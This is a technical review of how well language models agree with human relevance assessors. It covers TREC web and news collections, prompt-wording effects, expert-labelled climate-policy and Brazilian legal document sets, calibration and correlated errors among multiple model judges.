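TREC's assessors had already graded tens of thousands of web passages by the time language models were good enough to try as judges, so researchers could test a model without buying new labels. They gave it the same questions and passages and compared its grades with the published ones. Newer models have since replaced nearly all those tested before 2025, so the early figures are now of historical interest, but many of the same difficulties appear in later work.

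### GPT-3.5 and the 2021 passages

Faggioli and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2023 with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. For a pilot, they drew 100 passages of each grade from the 2021 TREC task and asked the model whether each one was relevant to its question. It labeled 89 of the perfectly relevant passages, 65 of the highly relevant ones and 16 of the irrelevant ones as relevant. Its agreement with the assessors, measured by kappa, was 0.40. On long news documents from an older TREC collection, it agreed with the assessors on 90% of the documents they had judged irrelevant but only 47% of those they had judged relevant.

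They then had the model regrade all 10,828 pairs that the 2021 assessors had labelled, using a longer prompt with five graded examples. This cost about one cent per label, or $111.90 in total. Human labels in a similar project cost 25 cents each. Kappa was 0.26 when grades 2 and 3 were counted as relevant, down from 0.40 in the pilot. The drop is weak evidence about the effect of the longer prompt, because the pilot also had a different mix of grades.

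| | Assessor: relevant | Assessor: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: relevant | 1,433 | 1,262 |
| GPT-3.5: not relevant | 1,994 | 6,139 |

These counts give a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.42. GPT-3.5 was too strict overall, accepting 2,695 passages where the assessors had accepted 3,427. Most of its false positives were grade 1 passages, which were on the right subject but didn't answer the question. It accepted 26% of these (805 of 3,063) and 11% of the irrelevant passages (457 of 4,338).

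Faggioli and colleagues compare this result with a human-human kappa of 0.52 from work that Gordon Cormack and colleagues published in 1998, in which a second group of assessors relabelled news documents. TREC's news searches came with written descriptions that the web searches lacked, so people, too, would probably agree less about the web passages. Parry and colleagues' yes/no kappa of about 0.3 on the 2019 passages suggests that they do.

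### How much the wording matters

Later in 2023, Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported a kappa of 0.64 for an in-house version of GPT-4. They had a stronger model and longer prompts, but they also used TREC's older news documents and the looser definition of relevance that goes with them.

Their choice of sample also raised the kappa. They drew 1,000 documents that assessors had called highly relevant, 1,000 relevant and 1,000 not relevant, so two-thirds of the sample was relevant, compared with under 6% of the labelled collection. A kappa of 0.64 with 17% of labels wrong implies that the judge labelled as relevant about 80% of the relevant documents and a little over 10% of the others. Over the whole labelled collection, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.3 and a kappa of about 0.4. The true figures may be lower still, because highly relevant documents, presumably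 the easiest to recognise, make up half of the relevant ones in the sample and only 6% in the collection.

Thomas and colleagues also tested how the contents of the prompt affect agreement with human labels. They ran all 32 combinations of five optional prompt elements on the same 3,000 pairs and got kappas from 0.20 to 0.64.

| Element of the prompt | What it adds | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|---|
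| Aspects | Ratings for topicality and trustworthiness before the overall grade | +0.21 |
| Narrative | The written rules on which pages count | +0.06 |
| Description | A fuller statement of what the searcher wants | +0.01 |
| Role | A line telling the model that it is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Multiple judges | An instruction to simulate five raters | −0.13 |

Thomas and colleagues had expected the role and the simulated raters to help. They suspect that rating aspects helps because it makes the model work in steps, and that the choice of aspects matters less. The narrative's small effect is also surprising, since the narrative contains the assessors' own rules. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the model already had enough information about these public subjects to infer most of the narrative's content.

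They then took the best combination and rewrote its instructions in 42 ways without changing the task. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. In one of the better versions, they asked the model to rate "how well it matches the query" and shortened the definitions of the grades, which raised kappa from 0.64 to 0.72. The differences in wording don't explain which versions would do well. A published kappa for one prompt is therefore only one value from a wide range, and a difference of 0.05 between two models could easily come from the phrasing.

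Developers can deal with this by trying several wordings on a set of expert labels and keeping the best. To test whether such a choice holds up, Thomas and colleagues randomly split their pairs into two halves 1,000 times. In 989 of the splits, the paraphrase that did best on one half also beat the original wording on the other half. Because documents for the same queries fell into both halves, this shows that the choice carries over to new documents, but not that it carries over to new questions, which a developer also needs. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) collected a wider range of wordings, with 90 prompts from 15 human experts and 15 language models, covering yes/no, graded and pairwise judgements.

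Microsoft's case for using the judge in Bing rests instead on labels from people who had just made the search themselves. Thomas and colleagues took about 2.5 million pairs of Bing results in which the searcher had preferred one to the other, and checked whether each kind of labeller put them in the same order. Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate, at a twentieth of the crowd's cost. The searchers' labels are a better reference than TREC's, but a test of order doesn't penalise a judge for grading everything too high. Outsiders also cannot repeat the result, because the prompt behind it came from private experiments.

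### Why the middle grades are hardest

Upadhyay and colleagues built UMBRELA so that outsiders could at least repeat the method. They adapted the best Microsoft prompt to the four grades of the passage task and had GPT-4o regrade the TREC collections from 2019 to 2023. Kappa was between 0.31 and 0.37 on four grades and between 0.42 and 0.50 on yes/no labels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both graded the same 2021 pool, with a yes/no kappa of 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.49 for GPT-4o, but their prompts also differed.

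The improvement varied by grade. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the assessor's grade. The GPT-3.5 column is calculated from Faggioli and colleagues' counts, and the GPT-4o column gives Upadhyay and colleagues' rough figures across all five years.

| Assessor's grade | GPT-3.5, 2021 passages | GPT-4o, 2019 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | 79% | about 75% |
| 1, related | 26% | about 50% |
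| 2, highly relevant | 25% | about 30% |
| 3, perfectly relevant | 23% | about 45% |

GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5 on grades 1 and 3 but hardly better on grade 2. Part of the reason is that a judge can miss a middle grade in either direction, but can only grade an irrelevant passage too high or a perfect one too low. People can also reasonably differ about how unclear or buried an answer has to be to fit the definition of grade 2. Faggioli and colleagues suspected that assessors use subtle details for this grade that the model does not detect.

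Some of the error is probably in the reference labels, since assessors disagree with each other mostly about borderline passages. The direction of the errors still matters a lot for a RAG system, because a filter would discard any passage labelled below the cut-off, and GPT-3.5 put 65% of the grade 2 passages there.

In some of the large disagreements, the judge seems to have been right. Upadhyay and colleagues looked at passages in the 2019 data that assessors had graded 3 and GPT-4o had graded 0. One question asked about the daily life of Thai people, and the passage explained the colours of the Thai flag. Another asked for Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, and the passage described CPAP, a mask treatment used during sleep, without defining the term. They side with the model on both, and it is hard to disagree. They found these cases by spot-checking, so the examples don't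 show how often the assessors were wrong.

TREC soon used UMBRELA live in its RAG evaluation. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that assessors there applied stricter criteria than the model did.

### Forty-two sets of labels for the same passages

The LLMJudge challenge, held at a 2024 workshop and written up by Rahmani and colleagues the next year, avoided the problem of differing samples by giving everyone the same 4,423 pairs. The pairs covered 25 questions from the 2023 TREC task, 15 of them real searches and 10 written by language models. Eight teams took part and could tune their methods on the assessors' labels for another 25 questions. The organisers added nine baselines of their own.

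On the four-grade scale, kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.29 and Krippendorff's alpha from 0.10 to 0.50. GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt had the highest kappa. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters came second, at 0.28, after its team trained it on assessors' labels from 2019 to 2022. Adding the challenge's own tuning labels to the training data lowered its kappa to 0.26. Another team saw a similar drop when it combined the same two kinds of labels. One explanation is that the tuning questions did not represent the test questions well, since assessors had judged 62% of the tuning passages irrelevant but only 45% of the test passages.

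The judges also differed widely in how many pairs they graded 2 or 3. The assessors gave those grades to 1,185 pairs, while the strictest set of labels had 90 such pairs and the most lenient had 2,645. The most lenient set came from a Llama 3 model that graded four criteria separately, but it still produced almost the same ranking of search systems as the assessors' labels, with a tau of 0.95. The GPT-4o labels with the best kappa were stricter than the assessors', with 857 pairs graded 2 or 3.

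The clearest example of how the cut-off changes the order of the submissions comes from four sets of labels that all used GPT-4o.

| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Kappa, four grades | Grades 1 to 3 relevant | Grades 2 and 3 relevant | Only grade 3 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA prompt | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Microsoft prompt with graded examples | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Plain request for a grade | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
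| Lower of two UMBRELA grades | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

A different one of the 42 sets ranked first in each column, and this table includes all four. The plain request ranked first when grade 1 was enough to count as relevant, but 11th at the usual cut-off of grade 2. The last method collected the grade twice, once as a number and once in words, and kept the lower answer. It ranked first when only grade 3 counted, but 15th at the usual cut-off.

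Most of these gaps are too small to mean much with 25 questions. The exception is the column for grades 2 and 3, where the same model ranges from 0.34 to 0.43 depending on the prompt. The prompt matters most here, where the labels separate passages that answer the question from passages that are only on the same topic. It makes almost no difference in the other two yes/no columns.

### Comparing passages instead of grading them

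All the judges so far grade one passage at a time, which researchers call pointwise judgement. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) uses GPT-4o to compare two pointwise methods, yes/no labels and UMBRELA's grades, with several alternatives. In the pairwise method, the model sees two passages and picks the more relevant one. It then repeats the comparison with the order swapped, and a changed answer counts as a tie. A passage's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The nugget methods break the question into smaller questions or facts, called nuggets, and check how many of them each passage covers.

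To compare methods with such different outputs, Arabzadeh and Clarke took pairs of passages that people had graded differently and checked whether each method put them in the same order. They used three TREC collections and a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers. When one passage had the highest grade for its question and the other was irrelevant, the pairwise method agreed with people 91% of the time and UMBRELA 79%. When the second passage had an intermediate grade instead, the pairwise method's agreement fell to 71%. Yes/no labels were of little use for that finer comparison because 77% of the pairs tied.

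For ranking search systems, however, pointwise methods came closest to the official ranking on all three TREC collections. UMBRELA reached a tau of 0.92 on 2019, as did yes/no labels on 2020. The pairwise method scored 0.91 on 2019 but only 0.82 on 2021. Arabzadeh and Clarke point out that the official ranking is based on pointwise grades, which may favour methods that work the same way.

Neither test suits a RAG filter well. A pairwise judge picks the better of two passages, but that passage may still not answer the question, and the method has no natural cutoff for accepting passages. The comparison of orders also skips the hardest distinction, between grades 1 and 2, when a question's best passages have grade 3. Both grades then fall into the middle group, and Arabzadeh and Clarke do not compare passages within a group.

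Another alternative to short grade definitions is a more detailed set of instructions. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 model batches of labelled passages and asked it to explain the labels. Over three rounds, o1 turned its explanations into rules for each grade, covering intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. Two Llama 3 models then graded passages by these rules. Yes/no kappa was 0.46 on the 2019 collection and 0.35 on 2020. Farzi and Dietz got 0.45 and 0.34 with the short UMBRELA prompt on the larger of the two models, so the rules barely improved agreement with assessors.

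The rules had a less consistent effect on rankings. With the smaller Llama model, the system ranking on the 2019 data improved to a tau of 0.92, better than with any of the simpler prompts that Dewan and colleagues compared. On the LLMJudge data, tau fell to 0.56, where the UMBRELA prompt had reached 0.93. Asking the model to reason about each of the five features before giving a label raised tau to 0.70. Written rules make a judge's decisions easier to inspect, which was part of the aim, but they don't always improve those decisions.

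### Newer models

Agreement has clearly risen on the old news documents and only slightly on web passages. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) repeated the Microsoft experiment with 11 open models on the same 3,000 pairs. Nine matched or beat the original kappa of 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. The weakest reached only 0.24, mainly because about half of its answers were in an unreadable format. Thomas and colleagues had checked that their GPT-4 could not reproduce TREC's labels from memory, but that check doesn't cover later models, which may have memorized the labels because they have been public for about two decades.

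The passage results have changed less. The table compares three judges and Parry and colleagues' retrieval researchers with the original assessors. The DeepSeek figures come from Farzi and Dietz. Those for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, come from Keller and colleagues, who report only four-grade kappa for it.

| Labeller | 2019, four grades | 2019, yes/no | 2020, four grades | 2020, yes/no |
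|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.41 | – | 0.39 | – |
| Retrieval researchers | 0.11 to 0.19 | about 0.3 | – | – |

A change of wording can easily produce a gain of 0.04 or 0.05. Keller and colleagues tested only open models, so their results don't show how the strongest closed models of 2026 would do.

The level at which two people agree with each other is evidently not a ceiling for a model, so it doesn't explain the plateau. On the 2019 passages, all three judges already score well above the retrieval researchers, although the samples differ and the models may have seen the published labels in training. Farzi and Dietz concentrate on the 2023 collection because of this possible exposure. The assessors' consistency with themselves may be a tighter limit. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier finding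 that assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

Newer model judges have not exceeded the agreement between people everywhere either. On Brazilian legal documents, Fernandes and colleagues found weighted kappas of 0.55 to 0.73 between people. Most pairings of a person with a model, including GPT-5 mini, had kappas between 0.41 and 0.60.

Keller and colleagues raised agreement on the passages by telling the judge more about what the searcher wanted. They had a language model write the missing description and narrative for each web question. When that model had only the question, gpt-oss-120b's four-grade kappa fell from 0.41 to 0.37 on the 2019 passages and barely changed on the 2020 passages. When they also gave it one relevant and one irrelevant passage, kappa rose to 0.46 for 2019 and 0.45 for 2020. The extra agreement therefore came mostly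 from the two labelled passages, which a developer would have to get from someone who knows what counts as an answer.

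## Climate policy questions: a judge tuned to two domain experts

TREC's assessors are experienced graders but not specialists in the subjects they grade. In 2024, Climate Policy Radar, a non-profit that runs a search engine for climate laws, policies and court decisions, tested a prototype RAG system that answers questions about individual documents. Two domain experts graded passages that the system's search had found. The researchers then edited the prompt for GPT-4o, the judge, to bring its labels closer to the experts'.

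### The published score

The study used 194 synthetic questions, meaning that a language model wrote them in place of users. The experts graded a sample of passages from the top 30 search results on a scale from 0 to 2. Against their labels, GPT-4o had a precision of 82.3%, a recall of 69.0% and an F1 of 75.3%. (The harmonic mean of the first two figures is 75.1%, so the three don't quite fit together, but the gap is too small to matter.)

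For every 100 passages that counted as relevant, the judge accepted 69, and it also wrongly accepted about 15 irrelevant ones. It accepted about 84 in all, so it was stricter than the reference labels. GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt was also stricter than the assessors in the LLMJudge challenge.

The judge's recall of 69.0% doesn't account for relevant passages that the search left out of its top 30, because nobody graded them. Its precision is also specific to this sample, because top results contain a larger share of relevant passages than the rest of a document does.

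### How the reference labels shape the score

The researchers merged the two experts' labels by taking the higher grade and counted only grade 2 as relevant, so a single 2 from either expert was enough. A passage graded 2 and 0 counted as relevant, but one graded 1 and 1 did not, although both average 1.

For example, suppose each expert gives 30 passages a 2, and 20 of those passages get a 2 from both. Then 40 passages have at least one 2. The judge accepts 18 of the 20 that both experts gave a 2, 10 of the 20 that only one did (five from each expert), and six that neither did.

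| A passage counts as relevant if | Relevant passages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either expert gave it a 2 | 40 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| One particular expert gave it a 2 | 30 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Both experts gave it a 2 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The top row is close to the published figures. The judge's labels are the same in every row, but they look strict in the top row and lenient in the bottom one. Taking the higher grade makes sense if each expert sometimes sees a use for a passage that the other misses, but less sense if one of them is a generous grader.

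With the cut-off at grade 2, partly useful passages count as irrelevant. If grade 1 also counted as relevant and the judge accepted the same passages, its precision could only stay the same or rise, but a judge this strict might well miss many of the newly relevant passages. A high cut-off suits a question with one answer, such as the year of a net-zero target. Answering a question about how a country supports adaptation may take several passages that each cover a small part of the answer.

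Editing the prompt to match the experts is a mild form of training. The 75.3% is a fair estimate for new questions only if the researchers tested the prompt on labels they hadn't used to edit it. Otherwise it is probably too high. Thomas and colleagues found that agreement is very sensitive to paraphrase, so it is easy to pick a wording that happens to suit one set of labels. Climate Policy Radar published its labelled data, so others can run a stricter test by using some of the questions to edit a prompt and the rest to score it.

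### What the experts knew and the judge did not

Prompt editing could not have removed some of the disagreements. The experts' reasons for their labels included useful text near the passage, vague wording and missing information about the document. A judge that sees only one passage has trouble with all of these.

A passage may end with "the following sectors must report their emissions", with the list in the next passage. An expert who knows the list is there may give the first passage a high grade. "The authority shall take appropriate measures" could be relevant to almost any question, and only the rest of the law shows which measures it means. A sentence about targets that apply "from next year" is of little use without the document's date, and "the Ministry" could belong to any country.

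One remedy is to give the judge the neighbouring passages and the document's title, date and country. The judge should see the surrounding text if the system adds it before writing the answer. But if the answer-writing model gets only the passage, the expert's grade, which counts nearby text, overstates how much the passage will help, and the judge's lower grade may be the better guide.

Relevance can also depend on what else the search has found. In *DIRAS*, a study of judges for companies' climate reports, Ni, Schimanski and colleagues (2024) discuss an example in which the question is how a company identifies and assesses climate-related risks, and the passage describes a certified management system for quality, environment, and health and safety. Such a system might cover climate risks or only problems like water pollution. They ask whether a reader would accept the passage if it were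 the only information about the company, and how the label should change if fifteen clearly relevant passages were also available. A judge that reads passages one by one can't take the other passages into account.

In other cases the missing information is about the searcher. *Problem Solving at CPR*, Pim's account of Climate Policy Radar's more recent search tests, gives the example of "NZ", which could mean New Zealand or net zero. The organisation now writes pass/fail tests for common kinds of search, and the test for "NZ" requires results on both subjects, so nobody has to decide which passages are relevant to an ambiguous query. These tests can show that a change has broken something, but not how much better one search engine is than another, so the organisation plans to have its experts compare results from different engines.

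### Choosing a judge by the cost of its errors

The 2024 study also compared judges on a separate task, detecting "policy violations", which are answers that broke the rules for what the system may write. The researchers chose Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro over OpenAI's GPT-4, although GPT-4 had a slightly higher F1. Newer models have since replaced both. Precision and the last two rows of the table were calculated from the published recall and F1.

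| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.961 | 0.865 |
| F1 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| Precision | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Missed, per 100 violations | about 4 | about 14 |
| False alarms, per 100 violations | about 81 | about 61 |

Gemini catches about ten more violations per hundred but raises about 21 more false alarms. F1 does not account for how much harm each kind of error does. Gemini is the better choice if a missed violation does more than about twice the harm of a false alarm. That seems likely for a tool that informs policy decisions, because a missed violation reaches the user, while a false alarm may lead only to a second look or a withheld answer.

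The same reasoning applies to relevance labels if the judge gives a probability instead of a bare yes or no. Accepting a passage is worthwhile when

> probability of relevance > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a relevant passage is four times as bad as letting an irrelevant one through, the threshold is 0.2. If the reverse is true, it is 0.8. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the passages with a probability of 0.8 are relevant.

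### Training small models to give probabilities

Ni and colleagues wanted probabilities of this kind from models cheap enough to label every passage in a collection. They took 31 questions from a tool that answers questions about companies' climate reports. GPT-4 wrote a definition of relevance for each question, with an explanation and examples of useful information. It then labelled 1,200 question-passage pairs and gave a confidence level for each. The researchers trained three small open models on this output.

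The test used 11 questions and 30 reports that were not part of the training. Two researchers in climate-related language processing graded 660 pairs as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant, and a climate specialist resolved their conflicts instead of automatically taking the higher grade. Although they had a written definition for every question, the two researchers hardly agreed on which passages were partially relevant. Their kappa was 0.13 for that grade, compared with 0.68 overall.

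| Judge | F1 | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3 (8B), trained | 82.1 | 89.2 | 91.4 |
| Phi-3 mini, trained | 73.2 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Gemma (7B), trained | 67.1 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 74.2 | 85.5 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model can match GPT-4, which holds for ranking and calibration, but Llama 3 is four points behind on yes/no labels. The F1 of 82.1 isn't comparable with Climate Policy Radar's 75.3 because the two use different definitions of relevance. Under the DIRAS prompt, a passage can be helpful even if it addresses only part of the question, which is nearly the opposite of Climate Policy Radar's rule of counting only grade 2.

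The small models' probabilities came from the weight each model gave to "Yes" or "No" as its next word. This mostly worked better than asking a model to state its confidence as a number, although for GPT-4 the stated number was better overall. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering usually made the results worse.

The written definitions raised GPT-4's F1 only slightly, from 84.1 to 86.3. Labelled examples lowered it. With a prompt adapted from ARES, another system for evaluating RAG, F1 fell from 52.6 without examples to 24.2 with sixteen. The ARES prompt scored much lower even without examples, so these results don't directly compare examples with definitions, but the fall within that prompt is too large to ignore.

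Ni and colleagues then ran the trained Llama 3 on a larger collection that human analysts had labelled while reading whole reports. A person rechecked 200 cases in which the model and the original label disagreed. The model was right in 85% of the cases where its confidence was above 0.95, but in only 37% of the others, so its confidence was a useful guide to when to overrule a label. However, the check relied on GPT-4's written definitions, which may differ from what the analysts had in mind. For example, one analyst had accepted a company's general commitment to a net-zero economy as an answer to whether its targets refer to external climate goals. The model rejected the passage, which names no such goal.

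Ni and colleagues also suggest giving the answer-writing model every passage that scores above a threshold, rather than a fixed number, so that a broad question can draw on more text than a narrow one. They suggest lowering the threshold for summaries.

### Setting a threshold from expert labels

Without calibrated probabilities, a developer can still find a threshold by trial. Microsoft's *Efficient Ground Truth Generation for Search Evaluation* (2025) describes a project on technical manuals, where the experts worked on a production floor and had little time for labelling. GPT-4o scored each page from 0 to 5 based on an image of it. The experts labelled about 30% of the set, and the team compared these labels with the scores. A threshold of 4 kept about 90% of the pages the experts called relevant.

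The search results and GPT-4o's scores together cut the 42,297 possible pairs (23 queries × 1,839 documents) to 246 for the experts to review. Microsoft doesn't report the threshold's precision, but this matters less here than it would elsewhere because the experts see every page that passes and can reject the bad ones. The 10% of relevant pages that the threshold misses are a greater concern because no expert reviews them. The finished test set counts them as irrelevant, so a better search system gets no credit for finding them. The team also chose the threshold using the same labels that gave the 90% figure, so it may keep a smaller share of relevant pages on new queries.

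### Expert checks of newer models

The most recent checks in climate and environmental work concern claims in generated text rather than the relevance of passages, but the question of which errors count applies there too. *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for environmental disputes over data centres, compares GPT-4o with the much newer GPT-6 Astra. Four researchers working in pairs labelled 185 claims as supported or unsupported by the evidence, giving 370 labels. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures, assuming each label counts once. The bottom row is a hypothetical judge that accepts every claim.

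| Labeller | Agreement with the researchers | Claims flagged as unsupported | Share of the researchers' flags matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 3.8% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.1% | 13.5% | 43% |
| Another researcher | 88.6% | 9.5% | 40% |
| A judge that flags nothing | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o has higher agreement with the researchers than Astra does, mainly because it seldom flags anything. Astra catches about as many of one researcher's flags as a second researcher does, but the researchers confirm only about 30% of Astra's flags, compared with 40% of each other's. These figures are based on only 35 flags. The study used agreement between people as its test of a judge's reliability, and GPT-4o passes that test even though it misses most of the unsupported claims. The study sensibly reports results from both judges.

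Specialists can be an unreliable reference for such labels too. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on automated weather reports, three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral, and kappa between pairs of them was only 0.21 to 0.31. Models and experts agreed most when the majority label of three model judges was compared with the majority label of the meteorologists. *My Climate Copilot User Study Annotations* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, contains 357 annotations from 13 experts and would allow similar tests on answers about climate adaptation. With three or more experts per item, a majority vote keeps one generous grader from deciding the label, whereas under Climate Policy Radar's rule a single grade of 2 could decide it.

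## Legal and regulatory questions: experts who disagree with each other

Most legal collections have only one expert label per document, but NormasTCU, the Brazilian collection mentioned earlier, has up to four. Its 14,469 documents are rules and other official acts of the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending. Fernandes and colleagues took 46 common searches from the court's search engine, on subjects ranging from its code of ethics to overnight parking in its garage, and rewrote some as fuller phrases.

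### Four auditors

Four of the court's auditors, from different departments, independently graded a pool of about 20 documents per query. All four had helped curate the collection, so they knew it well. They graded a document 2 if it directly answered the query, 1 if it covered the topic only partly or insufficiently, and 0 if it was on another subject. The published set has 812 query-document pairs and 3,048 labels.

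The auditors grading each pair all gave the same grade on 54% of pairs, mostly a 0. They differed by one grade on 28%, and on the other 18% at least one auditor gave a 0 and another a 2.

The query "rules of procedure" shows how auditors can disagree. The court has such rules, its training institute has its own, and later acts amended both. One auditor might accept every related act, another might give amendments only a 1, and a third might reject everything about the institute. More careful reading would not remove this kind of disagreement, because nobody had told the auditors what the searcher wanted. A search engine wouldn't have that information either.

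### Six judges

Fernandes and colleagues tested three models: DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model for Portuguese. Each model graded all 812 pairs twice, once when prompted for only a grade and once when prompted to write a short justification first. The models read only a document's text, while the auditors also saw its title and summary.

| Pair of labellers | Quadratic weighted kappa |
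|---|---|
| Two auditors | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Two judges | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| A judge and an auditor | 0.32 to 0.53 |

The highest agreement between judges is less impressive than it looks because it compares GPT-5 mini's labels under the two prompts. But agreement between different models was also at least 0.63.

The highest agreement between a judge and an auditor (0.53) is below the lowest agreement between two auditors (0.55). If judges and auditors were assessing the same thing and differed only through independent errors, agreement between a judge and an auditor should fall between the levels within each group. The judges must therefore have something in common that the auditors don't share.

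The judges disagree with the auditors partly because they are more lenient. The auditors graded 57% to 67% of their pairs irrelevant, while the judges graded 26% to 52% irrelevant. Every judge gave fewer 0s in total than any auditor, even though two auditors skipped about 90 pairs each.

Fernandes and colleagues also checked how often a judge's grade fell within the range of the auditors' grades. In each cell, the first figure is for the prompt without a justification and the second is for the prompt with one.

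| Auditors' grades | Pairs | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 mini | Sabiazinho-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 360 | 77%, 76% | 51%, 53% | 62%, 48% |
| All 1 | 11 | 36%, 45% | 55%, 45% | 27%, 36% |
| All 2 | 66 | 71%, 82% | 85%, 86% | 86%, 85% |
| 0 and 1 | 135 | 87%, 81% | 69%, 75% | 59%, 64% |
| 1 and 2 | 90 | 82%, 86% | 97%, 100% | 93%, 97% |

On the remaining 150 pairs, the auditors' grades ran from 0 to 2, so any grade falls within the range. Including those, the judges were within range on 68% to 83% of all pairs, but a judge that gave every document a 0 would be within range on 79%. The first row is more informative. GPT-5 mini gave a higher grade to almost half of the documents that every auditor had rejected, and disagreement among the auditors can't explain that.

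Both prompts told the model that it was a relevance assessor for the court's rules. Assigning a role like this does not reliably bring a model's labels closer to those of people. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) told older models to act as an expert in each question's field. On TREC's 2020 web questions, GPT-4o came closer to the human labels on only 24% to 37% of questions, depending on how they described the expert, while Qwen2.5-72B did so on 63% to 69%.

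### What agreement among judges is worth

It is tempting to run several judges and trust a label when they agree. That would work well if their errors were independent, because independent judges would rarely all be wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far real judges fall short of this when choosing the better of two answers. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, then

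> effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation (ρ) of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but their ρ was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their errors were evidently not independent, even though the models come from three different companies.

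A small legal study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. Three senior law students and three judges rated GPT-5.4's analyses of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Krippendorff's alpha for ratings of how comprehensive the reasoning was was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that "reliability is not validity". They are right, but their figures support this only weakly, because the students' ratings clustered at 4 and 5 out of 5 and their average varied too little to correlate strongly with any judge's ratings. NormasTCU is better evidence because its auditors agreed fairly well with each other.

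Disagreement between model judges is more useful. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of answers to riddles from many cultures, two people disagreed about the accuracy of 27% of the answers on which two model judges disagreed, over eight times the rate for answers on which the judges agreed. A team with little expert time could therefore send the disputed passages to its experts first. It would still need to check some of the undisputed ones, because the judges in that study shared about two-thirds of their errors.

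### How the rankings of search systems changed

Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels and compared each ranking with the one from the auditors' averaged grades. They scored the systems on four measures. Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and recall at 10 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in those ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. The fourth is nDCG over the first ten results. The table gives Kendall's tau between each ranking and the auditors' ranking.

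| Measure | Six judges | Auditors 1 and 3 | Auditors 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG at 10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| MRR | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.92, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.67, 0.86 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.16, 0.30 |

Fernandes and colleagues recommend language-model judges for nDCG and MRR but not for precision or recall. The judges' leniency probably explains much of the difference. Precision and recall give a document graded 1 as much credit as a document graded 2. The reference has about 6.5 documents per query graded at least 1, while GPT-5 mini's labels have about 13, so a system can gain credit by filling its first page with loosely related rules. This affects nDCG less because a 1 earns only half as much as a 2.

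Asking the models for a justification hardly changed the size of their errors in individual grades, but it raised tau on nDCG from 0.81 to 0.92 for DeepSeek and from 0.87 to 0.92 for Sabiazinho. For GPT-5 mini, tau fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.90.

Some of the judges came closer to the reference ranking than individual auditors did. This supports the judges less than it seems to, because auditors 2 and 4 skipped 99 and 87 pairs, and missing labels can distort a ranking. Auditors 1 and 3, who labelled nearly everything, did at least as well as the best judge on nDCG and recall, but they had an advantage because their own grades are part of the average used for the reference ranking.

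### Making one reference from several experts

An average can produce a label that no expert gave. If two auditors give a document a 0 and two give it a 2, NormasTCU records a 1. Its reference contains 145 grades of 1, although the auditors unanimously gave a 1 to only 11 pairs. The label can also depend on how the average is rounded. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used a set of learner essays in which 46.8% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels, so the rounding rule decided nearly half of the labels.

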